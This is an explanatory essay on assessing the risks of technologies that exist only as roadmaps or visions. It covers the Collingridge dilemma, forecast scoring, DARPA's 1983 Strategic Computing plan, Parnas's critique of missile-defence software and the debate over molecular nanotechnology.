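# Evaluating the risks of AI systems that exist only as roadmaps and research programs

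## The problem of judging a technology before it exists

People often have to judge an AI system before anyone has built it. Governments decide whether to pay for it, companies set dates for it and critics warn about it while it exists only in a roadmap or a funding call. A roadmap is a published plan listing future capabilities and the dates by which they should exist. In a funding call, a funder publicly invites research proposals and explains what it wants built and why. Judging systems at this stage is a form of technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences to inform decisions about it.

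In October 1983, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published a plan for a vehicle that would drive itself across open country, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. None of these machines existed. Anyone who wanted to know whether they would be dangerous had to rely on DARPA's stated aims, budget and milestones, some early laboratory prototypes and the opinions of researchers.

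Some kinds of evidence about a planned AI system are more useful than others. Aims and budgets show what a funder wants and how strongly, but little about whether the system can work. Milestones are more useful because outsiders can check them when the date arrives. A prototype shows what is possible in a laboratory, usually on an easier version of the task. Researchers know the most about what is feasible, but they are often applying for the funding, which may bias their judgment.

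### The Office of Technology Assessment

Worry about experts with a stake in the programs they judged helped make technology assessment a formal part of government. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) lists this complaint with several others, including Representative Chuck Mosher's remark in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects. The office began work in 1974 and produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

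Advocates of technology assessment wanted to separate forecasting from policy decisions. Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling (2009), in *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight*, quote the physicist Harvey Brooks, who wrote in 1976 that assessment should ideally forecast the full spectrum of possible consequences, at least as probabilities, and leave the choice of policy to politics. In practice, analysts could not anticipate everything, partly because a society changes a technology as it adopts it. The analysis was also not neutral, because somebody had to decide beforehand what the problem was and which effects counted.

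The office's founders had also wanted an early-warning system. According to *The Future of Technology Assessment* (Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon, 2005), OTA largely abandoned such foresight work after members of Congress criticised it. Some saw little practical use in it. Many conservatives distrusted forecasts as a prelude to regulation and argued that they would fail anyway, like Thomas Edison's prediction that people would use the phonograph mainly to record the last bequests of the dying. Other critics called OTA's reports slow, costly or biased. In 1995, during a wider drive to shrink government, Congress ended OTA's funding, arguing that other bodies could do the same work. The office closed on 29 September, although Congress never repealed its statute.

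By then several European countries had set up similar offices, often on the American model, and Danish and Dutch practitioners had begun to involve citizens, trade unions and engineers in the assessment. Later variants include vision assessment, which analyses the claims, values and present effects of a vision of a future technology, and real-time technology assessment, which takes place within a research program as the research proceeds. In Washington, the Government Accountability Office took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that five members of the House introduced a bill in late October 2026 to rebuild OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology, citing AI as one of their reasons. The bill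 specifies no funding, but it would require the new office to answer questions within two weeks. That addresses the old complaint about slowness, though it probably suits questions about existing products better than questions about a ten-year plan.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge gave the standard account of why early assessment is hard, known as the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to foresee them and be able to change the technology. Early in its development, they can change it but do not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

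Collingridge's own example was the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that in 1908 the design and use of cars were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, the trouble with lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Now those effects are plain, but change is hard. In July 1908, the British MP Harold Cox asked the government to consider banning from public roads any motor vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on the level (Hansard, 1908). The ban would have been drastic, but easier to impose than any control on cars would be now. Cox's reason, however, was that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces, not the later problems that Croy describes.

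Controlling a technology late is difficult because by then it is entrenched. Other technologies have come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others too. People have also acquired an interest in keeping it.

Decision theorists distinguish choice under risk, where the chooser can list the possible outcomes and assign probabilities to them, from choice under ignorance, where the chooser cannot even complete the list. Collingridge held that decisions made early in a technology's development are choices under ignorance. If he was right, better forecasting will not resolve the dilemma, though most attempts to escape it had relied on better forecasting.

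### The remedy that usually goes missing

Authors who cite Collingridge tend to stop at the dilemma. He went on to propose a way of living with it, which was to choose technologies so that mistakes about them would be cheap. His term for this was corrigibility. By the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible if people can find out soon, and without spending much, that it was wrong, and if the error does little damage and is quick and cheap to undo. (AI safety researchers use the same word for an AI system that does not resist correction by its operators. Collingridge meant a property of decisions.)

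Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options alive so that they do not depend on one. They should prefer options with a low control cost, meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. Where that cost is unknown, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if those options fail. They should also watch for entrenchment and slow it down. His warning signs of an inflexible technology included long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers on responsible innovation took up only some of Collingridge's advice.

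Collingridge described a trap, the hedging circle, that applies directly to roadmaps. Energy planners assume that demand will grow and build power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which makes the forecast look correct. He also thought that competition between firms or nations makes correction harder, because rivals who all picture the same future race to reach it first and stop looking at alternatives.

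Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy's main objection starts from that point. To decide how much flexibility to buy, a developer needs some idea of how bad the mistakes will be and how much it will cost to detect them, but Collingridge had said that such things are unknowable early on. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. A less flexible route may also be reasonable when a problem is urgent, and Croy mentions the search for a cure for AIDS as an example.

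Collingridge's partial answer was that flexibility can be judged from the system alone, without knowing how the system will interact with the world. I think this is half right. Roadmaps often give lead times, unit size and capital cost years before anyone can say what the machine will do. These show which of two plans would be harder to reverse, but not how much reversibility is worth, so Croy's objection still holds on that point. Croy makes the more modest proposal that the alternatives under development should always include some corrigible ones.

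In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions behind the dilemma: that development has an early stage and a late one, though Collingridge was vague about where the line falls; that assessors need factual predictions of consequences; and that control comes from politicians and regulators outside the research, not from the researchers. They doubt all three for present-day research, which is so driven by purposes that an assessor can examine those purposes while funders are still setting the agenda. That is encouraging for anyone reading a funding call, which states what the research is intended to do even when its consequences are unknown. Liebert and Schmidt still defend Collingridge's ideas on keeping technology controllable as relevant, but they note that a strict reading of his criteria could stop new technologies altogether.

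Genus and Stirling also defend more of Collingridge's work than they reject. Their main criticism is that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence against powerful firms and ministries. They want to keep his focus on qualities that people can observe now, such as openness and reversibility, rather than on predicted outcomes.

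Experience since 1980 also weighs against the most pessimistic view of this problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of risk management and finds many successes, often because a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism. For example, chemists already understand the emissions from a new kind of factory. Parts of an AI plan are familiar in the same way. Engineers can estimate how much electricity a planned data centre will draw, but it is much harder to predict what people will do with the models trained there. General-purpose AI fits two descriptions on the article's list of difficult cases: risks that depend on social and political responses, and "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

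### Three questions that an assessment may answer

When people argue about a planned system, they often conflate three questions: whether anyone will build it, what harm it would do if built, and what to do now. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, similarly distinguish technology forecasting, which predicts the features of a future technology, from technology assessment, which evaluates its impacts and may recommend action.

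A person can correctly predict when a technology will arrive but be no help in judging whether it will be good or what harm it could do. In 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes, whom Croy quotes, predicted that by 2020 or shortly afterwards students would hold an intimate dialogue with a sophisticated computer tutor. The date was about right, given that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but we can't infer from it whether such a tutor is good for students. *Technology Assessment 2.0* (Lin, 2011) examined synthetic biology, the design of novel genetic material, at an early stage and described what could go wrong if synthesised organisms escaped or terrorists used them. This is a conditional forecast, an estimate of what would follow if a stated event occurred, and it can be sound even if the event never occurs.

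A hazard is something that could cause harm; a risk combines the harm with how likely it is. For a planned technology, that likelihood depends on whether it enters service and whether it causes harm if it does. Suppose an assessor gives a planned weapon a 20% chance of reaching service within ten years, and a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in that period if it does. The chance that it enters service and causes such an accident within ten years is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. A critic who says the weapon will never work is disputing the 20%, and an engineer who promises better safeguards is disputing the 10%.

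A probability estimate alone does not determine what to do. A 2% chance may justify a modest precaution but not a ban, and the right response also depends on how hard it would be to act later. One current approach is to set a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a developer or law requires specified safeguards. People can then agree on a response without agreeing on when AI will reach that level.

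### Scoring a track record

Once enough time has passed, a reader can compare an assessment with what happened. Some assessments of lead foresaw its harm and others missed it. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and the harm came by the route he described. Genus and Stirling recall that the findings of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

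A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not arrive even though nobody did much to prevent it. A self-defeating forecast also fails to come true, but because people acted on it. Nuclear power shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In the 1970s many people expected it to cause catastrophe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts zero projected radiation deaths from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. For Chernobyl in 1986, it counts roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards and about 4,000 projected later. These figures are far below what people expected, but fear of catastrophe was also one reason engineers and regulators built in many layers of protection. Whether the warnings were wrong or useful depends on how reactors would have performed without that protection, which nobody has tested.

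Some forecasts can't be scored. If an assessor warns that a system would cause accidents once deployed, and the funder cancels the system, the warning remains untested, though it may have been right. This often happens with assessments of roadmaps, so a record made up only of scorable cases leaves out much of the work.

Where a forecast is a probability for a clearly defined event, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event, take the probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score for a set of forecasts is the average:

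Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here is an invented assessor with three forecasts about a planned robot:

| Event | Probability given | Outcome | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prototype passes its test by the planned date | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| A customer buys the robot by the planned date | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| A serious failure occurs in a public trial | 0.1 | Yes (1) | 0.81 |

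The errors add up to 0.94, so the score is about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. The assessor's forecasts about the prototype and the sale were sensible, and most of the error came from a confident but wrong forecast about the trial. If the trial had gone smoothly, the score would have been about 0.05. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by.

Under this measure, assessors get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an assessor believes that a sale has a 30% chance, stating 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. Lower scores are better, so hedging with 0.5, which gives 0.25, and overconfidently stating 0, which gives 0.30, are both worse on average.

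The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of probability forecasts, is much weaker for rare disasters, which are often the reason for making an assessment. Suppose a type of accident has a true chance of 1 in 100. Over many such cases, a forecaster who always says 0 will average 0.0100, and one who correctly says 0.01 will average 0.0099, where lower is better. Hundreds of forecasts would barely separate the two, although only the second forecaster gives anyone a reason to take precautions.

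## DARPA's Strategic Computing plan and missile-defence software, 1983 to 1993

*Strategic Computing*, DARPA's plan of October 1983, is one of the easier roadmaps to assess because it gives dates and quantities for its three proposed machines. A robot vehicle would cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find targets and report its observations. A Pilot's Associate would monitor a fighter's systems, take spoken commands in a noisy cockpit and pass on the tactics of more experienced pilots. A naval battle-management system would estimate an enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses, and write and send the orders once the commander had chosen a response. DARPA expected the first five years to cost about $600 million.

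All three machines relied on expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. They also had to see, hear or read, and DARPA set goals for those abilities by US fiscal year. These are some of them:

| Ability | Early goal | Final goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | 1986: recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 1992: carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment |
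| Speech | 1986: recognise 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise | 1992: recognise sentences from any speaker, using 10,000 words, in moderate noise |
| Language | 1988: understand paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats | 1993: support planning by several users and understand streams of text |

The speech goals specify a vocabulary, a type of speaker and a noise level, but no error rate. It is much harder to say what would count as understanding a stream of text.

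The plan's dates were partly meant to help sell it to Congress. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, reports that the agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications and timelines he could show to Congress. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, preferred to fund the basic technology and see what it made possible. Under pressure from Cooper, Kahn asked specialists, most of them already in DARPA's research community, where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. A draft from July 1983 had stated that success would depend on technological breakthroughs, and nobody can schedule those in advance.

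Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* adds that DARPA set many of the benchmarks, including the speech vocabularies, with the needs of the three applications in mind. But a fleet commander's need for a 10,000-word vocabulary was not evidence that researchers could deliver one by 1992.

Readers could have checked some of the numbers at the time. DARPA reported that a university robot steering itself down corridors needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same computation would have had to run 15,000 times faster, before allowing for ditches, bushes and bad light. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second in one passage and a trillion in another. It also acknowledged that existing programs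 could recognise objects only in very specific settings, so faster computers alone would not be enough.

Robert Everett, president of the Mitre Corporation, and Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, made a similar objection in a Defense Science Board report of December 1984. They doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA supposed. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready for them. He recommended small, powerful computers like those the market was already producing. Roland and Shiman credit him with spotting an important trend that DARPA's program missed.

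### Machine judgment in unforeseen situations

Other critics worried about what the machines would do if they worked. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, from the circle around Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, published an assessment of the plan in 1984 and 1985. They wrote for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an electronic discussion about the threat of nuclear war. They argued that any computer system, including AI, may act inappropriately in situations its designers did not anticipate, so people should not let one make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

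DARPA's plan describes a recent conflict in which one side had a computerised radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar pointed at the middle of the group, jittered and lost all four. Engineers at home took several days to recreate the situation, reprogram the radar and fly the new software out. DARPA concluded that armed forces needed more intelligent machines. The critics' reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. A designer writes rules for the situations they can foresee, and an enemy looks for the ones they missed. Adding rules covers more situations, but the program still cannot reliably detect when it is in one that its rules don't cover.

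DARPA's partial answer was that expert systems could explain their reasoning to users, and that people could change the systems' rules quickly when circumstances changed. That would have helped the radar crews, who had days to respond. It helps less when the first mistake is the one that matters, and DARPA itself expected defence against nuclear missiles to require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems because an attack would be so fast. It also reported that commanders were uneasy about autonomous systems in the transition from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly.

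When Cooper testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on missile defence, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire at missiles in their first minutes of flight, and whether anyone could realistically consult the president. Cooper called the question hypothetical, as any question about an unbuilt system must be, and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a carnival. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want someone like Cooper in charge of the program.

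The critics' argument is incomplete, because people also misjudge unfamiliar situations. DARPA justified the Pilot's Associate by arguing that pilots in combat already had more information than they could absorb, so the useful comparison is between pilots with and without the assistant. The critics' argument is much stronger for a nuclear defence, where one error could be catastrophic and no person would have time to catch it. Their argument had little influence on the funding decision. Roland and Shiman report that opposition from these computer scientists, if anything, raised the program's standing in the Pentagon.

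### Parnas's argument about missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which newspapers called Star Wars, would have used sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight. Software would have had to detect attacking missiles, plot their trajectories, tell warheads from decoys, assign each target to a weapon and check whether the weapon had hit it.

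David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, sat on the government's panel on computing for this system. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. He told the New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general. In the essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, which is a more careful claim than predicting that it would fail.

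He began by contrasting software with most other engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in load or signal produces a small change in the result, so an engineer can test some cases and infer what happens between them. Software moves between separate states, and a tiny change in input can send it down a completely different path. A program with only 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion combinations of them, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take roughly 35 years.

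Parnas's first main premise was that the designers could not know the requirements. Programmers cannot write software to track a warhead without assuming something about how warheads and decoys behave, which the enemy decides and can change on the day of the attack. The designers also could not know how many targets would arrive, so they could not plan the computer's workload for a worst case, and they did not know which of their own sensors and communication links would survive. Parnas had seen programs cope well with broken components, but only where experience showed which failures to expect, those failures were rare and independent, and the system had spare capacity and could tolerate a missed deadline. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

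Missile-defence software also could not be tested under realistic conditions, because nobody could stage a full-scale nuclear attack. No organisation had ever installed a large software system without extensive realistic trials. Even for a minor change to an aircraft's software, the armed forces ran ground tests and then flight tests that came close to battle conditions, and errors still turned up in combat.

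Parnas added that nobody could repair the system during use, because a missile attack would be over before anyone could diagnose a fault. Working military software had become reliable through repair in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and he had heard of debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

Finally, the system would be larger than any that programmers had attempted, and contractors would keep changing its sensors and weapons separately. Size makes each of the other difficulties worse, but the argument does not depend on it, because even a small program would not deserve much trust if it faced unknown inputs, had never had a realistic trial and got only one chance.

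In much of the rest of the essays, Parnas rejects proposed ways around the problem. Expert systems would not help, in his view, because their programmers add a rule each time a case goes wrong, which makes the program hard to predict. There was also no expert to copy, since no human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Mathematical proofs of correctness at the time covered programs of under 500 lines. Much longer programs can now be proved correct, but his other objection to proofs still holds. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a specification for missile defence that they knew to be right.

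In a 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, and it counts against arguments that rest on complexity alone, but it does not address an enemy who can change the problem after the programmers have finished.

### The Eastport reply and the 1988 report

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published its answer in December 1985. It agreed that conventional software methods were inadequate for the task, and it criticised contractors for designing the weapons first and treating the software as something to add later. But it thought the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control. Each battle station would work largely by itself and exchange little information with the others. This would make the software simpler, allow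 the defence to survive the loss of some stations, and let engineers infer the performance of the whole system from tests on a few parts.

This is the best reply Parnas received, because it changes the design and so challenges his premises about size and lost components. In a 1987 article, he answered that a station would need data from others to pick out warheads, that a single station was already a very large software project, and that stations would affect one another even without exchanging messages. For instance, the targets one station misses become extra work for the next.

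Loose coordination also protects against independent failures much better than against shared ones. Suppose 100 stations each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about ten stations will fail, and the chance of losing more than half is practically zero. If all 100 run the same software and the 10% is the chance that a new decoy fools it, there is a 10% chance of losing every station at once. Testing one station cannot reveal that problem unless the testers have thought of the decoy.

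The two sides agreed on more than their public quarrel suggested. Both wanted the overall design settled before programming began, and both wanted a national test bed for simulating attacks. A simulator would have found many errors, but it could only produce attacks that its builders had imagined.

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took a position closer to Parnas's. Its report *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* concluded that there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. OTA did not expect software engineering to improve enough to change this in the foreseeable future. It based the finding on expert judgment rather than calculation, and did not say how large the probability was.

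### What happened by 1993

DARPA spent about $1 billion extra on computer research over the decade. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program produced some remarkable technology but never the machine intelligence it had promised. Speech recognition met its numerical goals, helped by faster computers from elsewhere in the program, and went into the Pilot's Associate. The most successful of the original applications was battle management for the Pacific Fleet, which had helped to develop the system from early on and whose headquarters used the test version as if it were finished. The program failed to produce general-purpose expert-system software that companies could adapt to any task.

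The land vehicle, built by the aerospace company Martin Marietta, did worse. Time reported that it mistook shadows for logs and had trouble at intersections. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country by a route it had worked out from map data and its own sensors. In a formal demonstration that November, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour against a target of 10, and steered round plastic dustbins at up to 8. These results were respectable against the intermediate targets, but far short of 60 kilometres an hour across country. The army had shown little interest, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

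The forecast was right about the direction of progress but wrong about the date. Carnegie Mellon University, which had built a rival vehicle with DARPA's money, later had a vehicle that drove itself on highways at up to 62 miles an hour. In October 2005, some 12 years after the original program ended, robot cars completed a 132-mile desert course in a race that DARPA organised, although they followed a marked route, mostly on dirt roads.

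The milestones may even have delayed the technology. Martin Marietta's engineers had to give regular public demonstrations and could not risk an embarrassing failure, so they avoided the more experimental methods university researchers were developing for them. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told DARPA in 1987 that the project was "too much demo-driven". Work on the vehicle had also started at the same time as the research it depended on, so the engineers began with what they could already buy.

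President George H. W. Bush reduced the missile shield's aim in 1991 to stopping a limited strike, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation running it and turned it mainly towards shorter-range missiles. By then the government had spent roughly $30 billion. It never built the battle-management system that Parnas had described. The cancellation does not show that he was right about the software, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the weapons and sensors had themselves proved difficult and expensive.

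### Why one kind of argument lasted better

To meet its deadlines, DARPA needed many separate things to go right. Suppose a milestone depends on faster computers, better algorithms, steady funding, competent management and a willing customer, and each has an 80% chance of being in place on time. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five is about 33%. Forecasters who find each part likely can easily be too confident about the whole. The land vehicle project lacked both the customer and the algorithms it needed.

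Parnas's argument relied on far fewer facts, and anyone could check them against the proposal. The enemy would choose the decoys, nobody could test the system in a real war beforehand, and there would be no time to fix it during one. None of this depended on how fast computers would become. He also made one prediction with a deadline, that 20 years of research would not enable him to build the system. No such shield existed when that period ended in 2005, though nobody had been trying to build one on that scale for more than a decade.

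Parnas's argument also lasted better because it claimed less. He said people would have no good grounds for trusting the system, which could be true even if it worked perfectly. He mentions a space shuttle launch that was prevented by an unlucky combination of events in the computers, despite extensive testing. This was the first attempt to launch the shuttle, in April 1981. NASA tried again two days later and the flight succeeded. A system can therefore work at its first real use, but NASA was able to postpone the launch when the computers failed, and a country under attack would not have had that option.

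In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in its software had built up over about 100 hours of continuous running, much longer than the designers had expected. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. The failure shows how the premises could combine in practice, since the tests had missed an unforeseen condition of use and the repair came too late. But one failure in a much simpler system is not enough to estimate how often a national shield would have failed.

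The argument depends on the shield's purpose. Reagan's words implied an almost perfect defence, and Parnas held the software to that standard. Some supporters wanted only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and even an unreliable defence might have done that. The danger then would have been American leaders trusting it more than the evidence justified.

The two programs also differed in corrigibility, Collingridge's term for how easily people can find and undo a mistake. DARPA could see its vehicle mistake a shadow for a log, and it abandoned the project after spending about $13 million on the first phase. The missile shield's most important errors would have stayed hidden until a war. This was a reason for caution in 1985, however likely people thought failure was.

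Nobody ever tested the stronger claim, that the shield would fail at first use. The government never built the shield, and only a nuclear attack would have been a real test of it. Decades of peace would not have shown whether the software worked. A war would have given only one result, and either outcome would have been consistent with OTA's unquantified "significant probability" of failure.

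## Molecular nanotechnology and the assessment of visions

Molecular nanotechnology was only a vision, a broad picture of what a future technology will do, often without a date or a budget. Its critics had less to examine than critics of the missile shield, who could study its mission, its budget and a list of its functions. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, microscopic machines that would build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. With the right instructions and raw materials, an assembler could also build another assembler.

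Both the hopes and the fears about molecular nanotechnology came from self-replication. Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines. Factories working this way could make almost anything cheaply. But escaped machines that could use ordinary matter to copy themselves might consume the living world, an outcome known as grey goo. Doubling stops when materials or energy run out, so the danger depends on which materials and energy sources the machines could use outside a factory, and the doubling calculation doesn't show this.

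In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience with an essay in *Wired* that urged scientists to give up some lines of research. As Coenen recounts in *Nanofuturismus* (2004), Joy drew on the ideas of Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and stressed their most disturbing side.

The US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in the same period and also made large promises. A 2002 report on combining nanotechnology with other fields anticipated a golden age of world peace and universal prosperity before the end of the century. Coenen reports that the US administration saw such enthusiasm as a way to attract young scientists and keep politicians and companies interested.

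### What laboratories could build

Laboratory work at the time supported only a small part of the vision, and nobody had made a nanoscale machine that could build another. In 1989 researchers at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, moving them one by one with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. The atoms sat on a nickel surface a few degrees above absolute zero, and the microscope was a large instrument under human control. Ten years later, physicists at Cornell University used a similar tip to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. Chemists could also make tiny carbon spheres and tubes, but through ordinary reactions involving vast numbers of molecules at once.

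Drexler had better evidence from biology. Ribosomes in living cells assemble proteins by following genetic instructions, and some bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, so molecular machinery that replicates is possible. This does not show that engineers could make such machinery work without water, or use it to build hard materials such as diamond.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that Drexler's assembler could not work. To control a reaction, it would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction site, but its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough of them. The atoms being held would also stick to the fingers. In a 2003 exchange, Drexler answered that his machines needed no such fingers because they would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work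 in water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler hoped to build.

Smalley's objection about fingers applied to a design that Drexler had not proposed. His objection about water was stronger, because Drexler's answer depended on reactions driven by mechanical positioning without a solvent. Drexler had calculations for these reactions but almost no experiments, so neither man could settle the matter by argument.

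An early version of the US nanotechnology act of 2003 called for an independent study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, was feasible. The final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, and Coenen says the change made the study superfluous. A representative of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, was pleased that politicians were not taking Drexler's ideas seriously. The National Research Council still examined the question, and concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become.

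### The three steps of vision assessment

Technology assessors in Germany could not ignore molecular nanotechnology, because their parliament's assessment office had to report on nanotechnology, and because futuristic visions were influencing research policy and serious newspapers. But assessors cannot work out the side effects of a machine when nobody knows how to build it.

John Grin and Armin Grunwald edited a book on vision assessment in 2000, and Grunwald went on to develop the method at an institute in Karlsruhe that also ran the parliamentary office. *Vision Assessment* (Frey, Dobroc and colleagues, 2022) divides the method into three steps, which are analysis, evaluation and management. The assessor first works out what a vision claims and what meaning it gives to the technology, then judges its assumptions about facts and values, and finally advises politicians and the public so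 that they do not mistake the vision for a forecast.

For the assembler, analysis means taking the vision apart. The grey-goo story needs several things to be true, and the evidence for them in 2004 was uneven:

| What the story needs | Evidence by 2004 |
| --- | --- |
| A device can place single atoms or molecules | Laboratories had done it slowly, with large instruments on prepared surfaces |
| A tiny machine can build many products this way | Calculations, but no working example |
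| The machine can build a complete copy of itself | Living cells do this, but no artificial nanoscale machine did |
| The copies can find materials and energy outdoors | Bacteria do this, but nobody had a design for a machine that could |

An analyst also looks at the hopes and fears in a vision. Coenen found images of paradise, apocalypse and the horn of plenty in the nanotechnology debate, and suspected that a fear of ageing and death drove many enthusiasts. Even if this is true, their motives are not evidence about the machines. It is more useful to notice that the abundance Drexler envisioned and the catastrophe Joy feared both required working replicators, so any evidence that replicators were impossible would have counted against both.

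Evaluation starts with the facts. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann distinguishes physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) from technical possibility (what people can build). Drexler had a reasonable case for the first and a much weaker one for the second. Suppose an assessor in 2004 had given each of the last three requirements in the table a 30% chance of being met within 30 years, assuming the earlier ones had been met. The chance of meeting all three would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. At 10% each, it would be 0.1%. These figures are invented, but the gap between them shows how little an assessor could say with confidence. Evaluation also covers values, such as who would own the assemblers and whether the abundance would reach the poor.

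The assembler caused the most trouble at the management step. The German parliamentary office recommended studies of whether Drexler's ideas were technically feasible. Coenen, who worked there, thought this advice was risky because the public might not follow a difficult technical study and might notice only that scientists were taking Drexler seriously. But saying nothing would have left the subject to thrillers such as Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of runaway nanorobots. The German research ministry sent a nanotechnology exhibition round the country by lorry, with a brochure that briefly covered Drexler's ideas and Smalley's criticism.

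Politicians in several parties worried that horror stories would turn the public against the whole field. This fear was rather speculative. Coenen cites a 2004 British survey in which people knew little about nanotechnology and had hardly been influenced by the horror stories.

### Using a vision without believing in it

The Karlsruhe researchers later decided that checking a vision against the facts was not enough. Heil, Frey and colleagues explain in *Einleitung* (2022) that many nanotechnology visions were too vague to check, and that a vision could affect funding and investment even when nobody took it literally. The researchers therefore began to study how people use visions in the present. People use them to link today's problems to a possible future, talk across disciplines, coordinate their work and recruit others.

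Andreas Lösch applies this approach to the assembler in his chapter of the volume by Frey and colleagues. At first, scientists, companies and officials argued about strange claims of self-replicating machines, and in doing so worked out what they wanted from nanotechnology. By about 2010 they had excluded the assembler from research policy as unrealistic. Funders concentrated on coatings, surfaces and instruments, and the debate about regulation narrowed to nanomaterials and nanoparticles. Lösch thinks this helped bring industry into the field. On this account the vision was highly effective, because people defined respectable nanotechnology by contrast with it.

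Lösch contrasts this with German field trials of "smart grids", which use software to balance electricity from many small and variable sources. The participants in these trials shared a vague vision and used it to agree on experiments.

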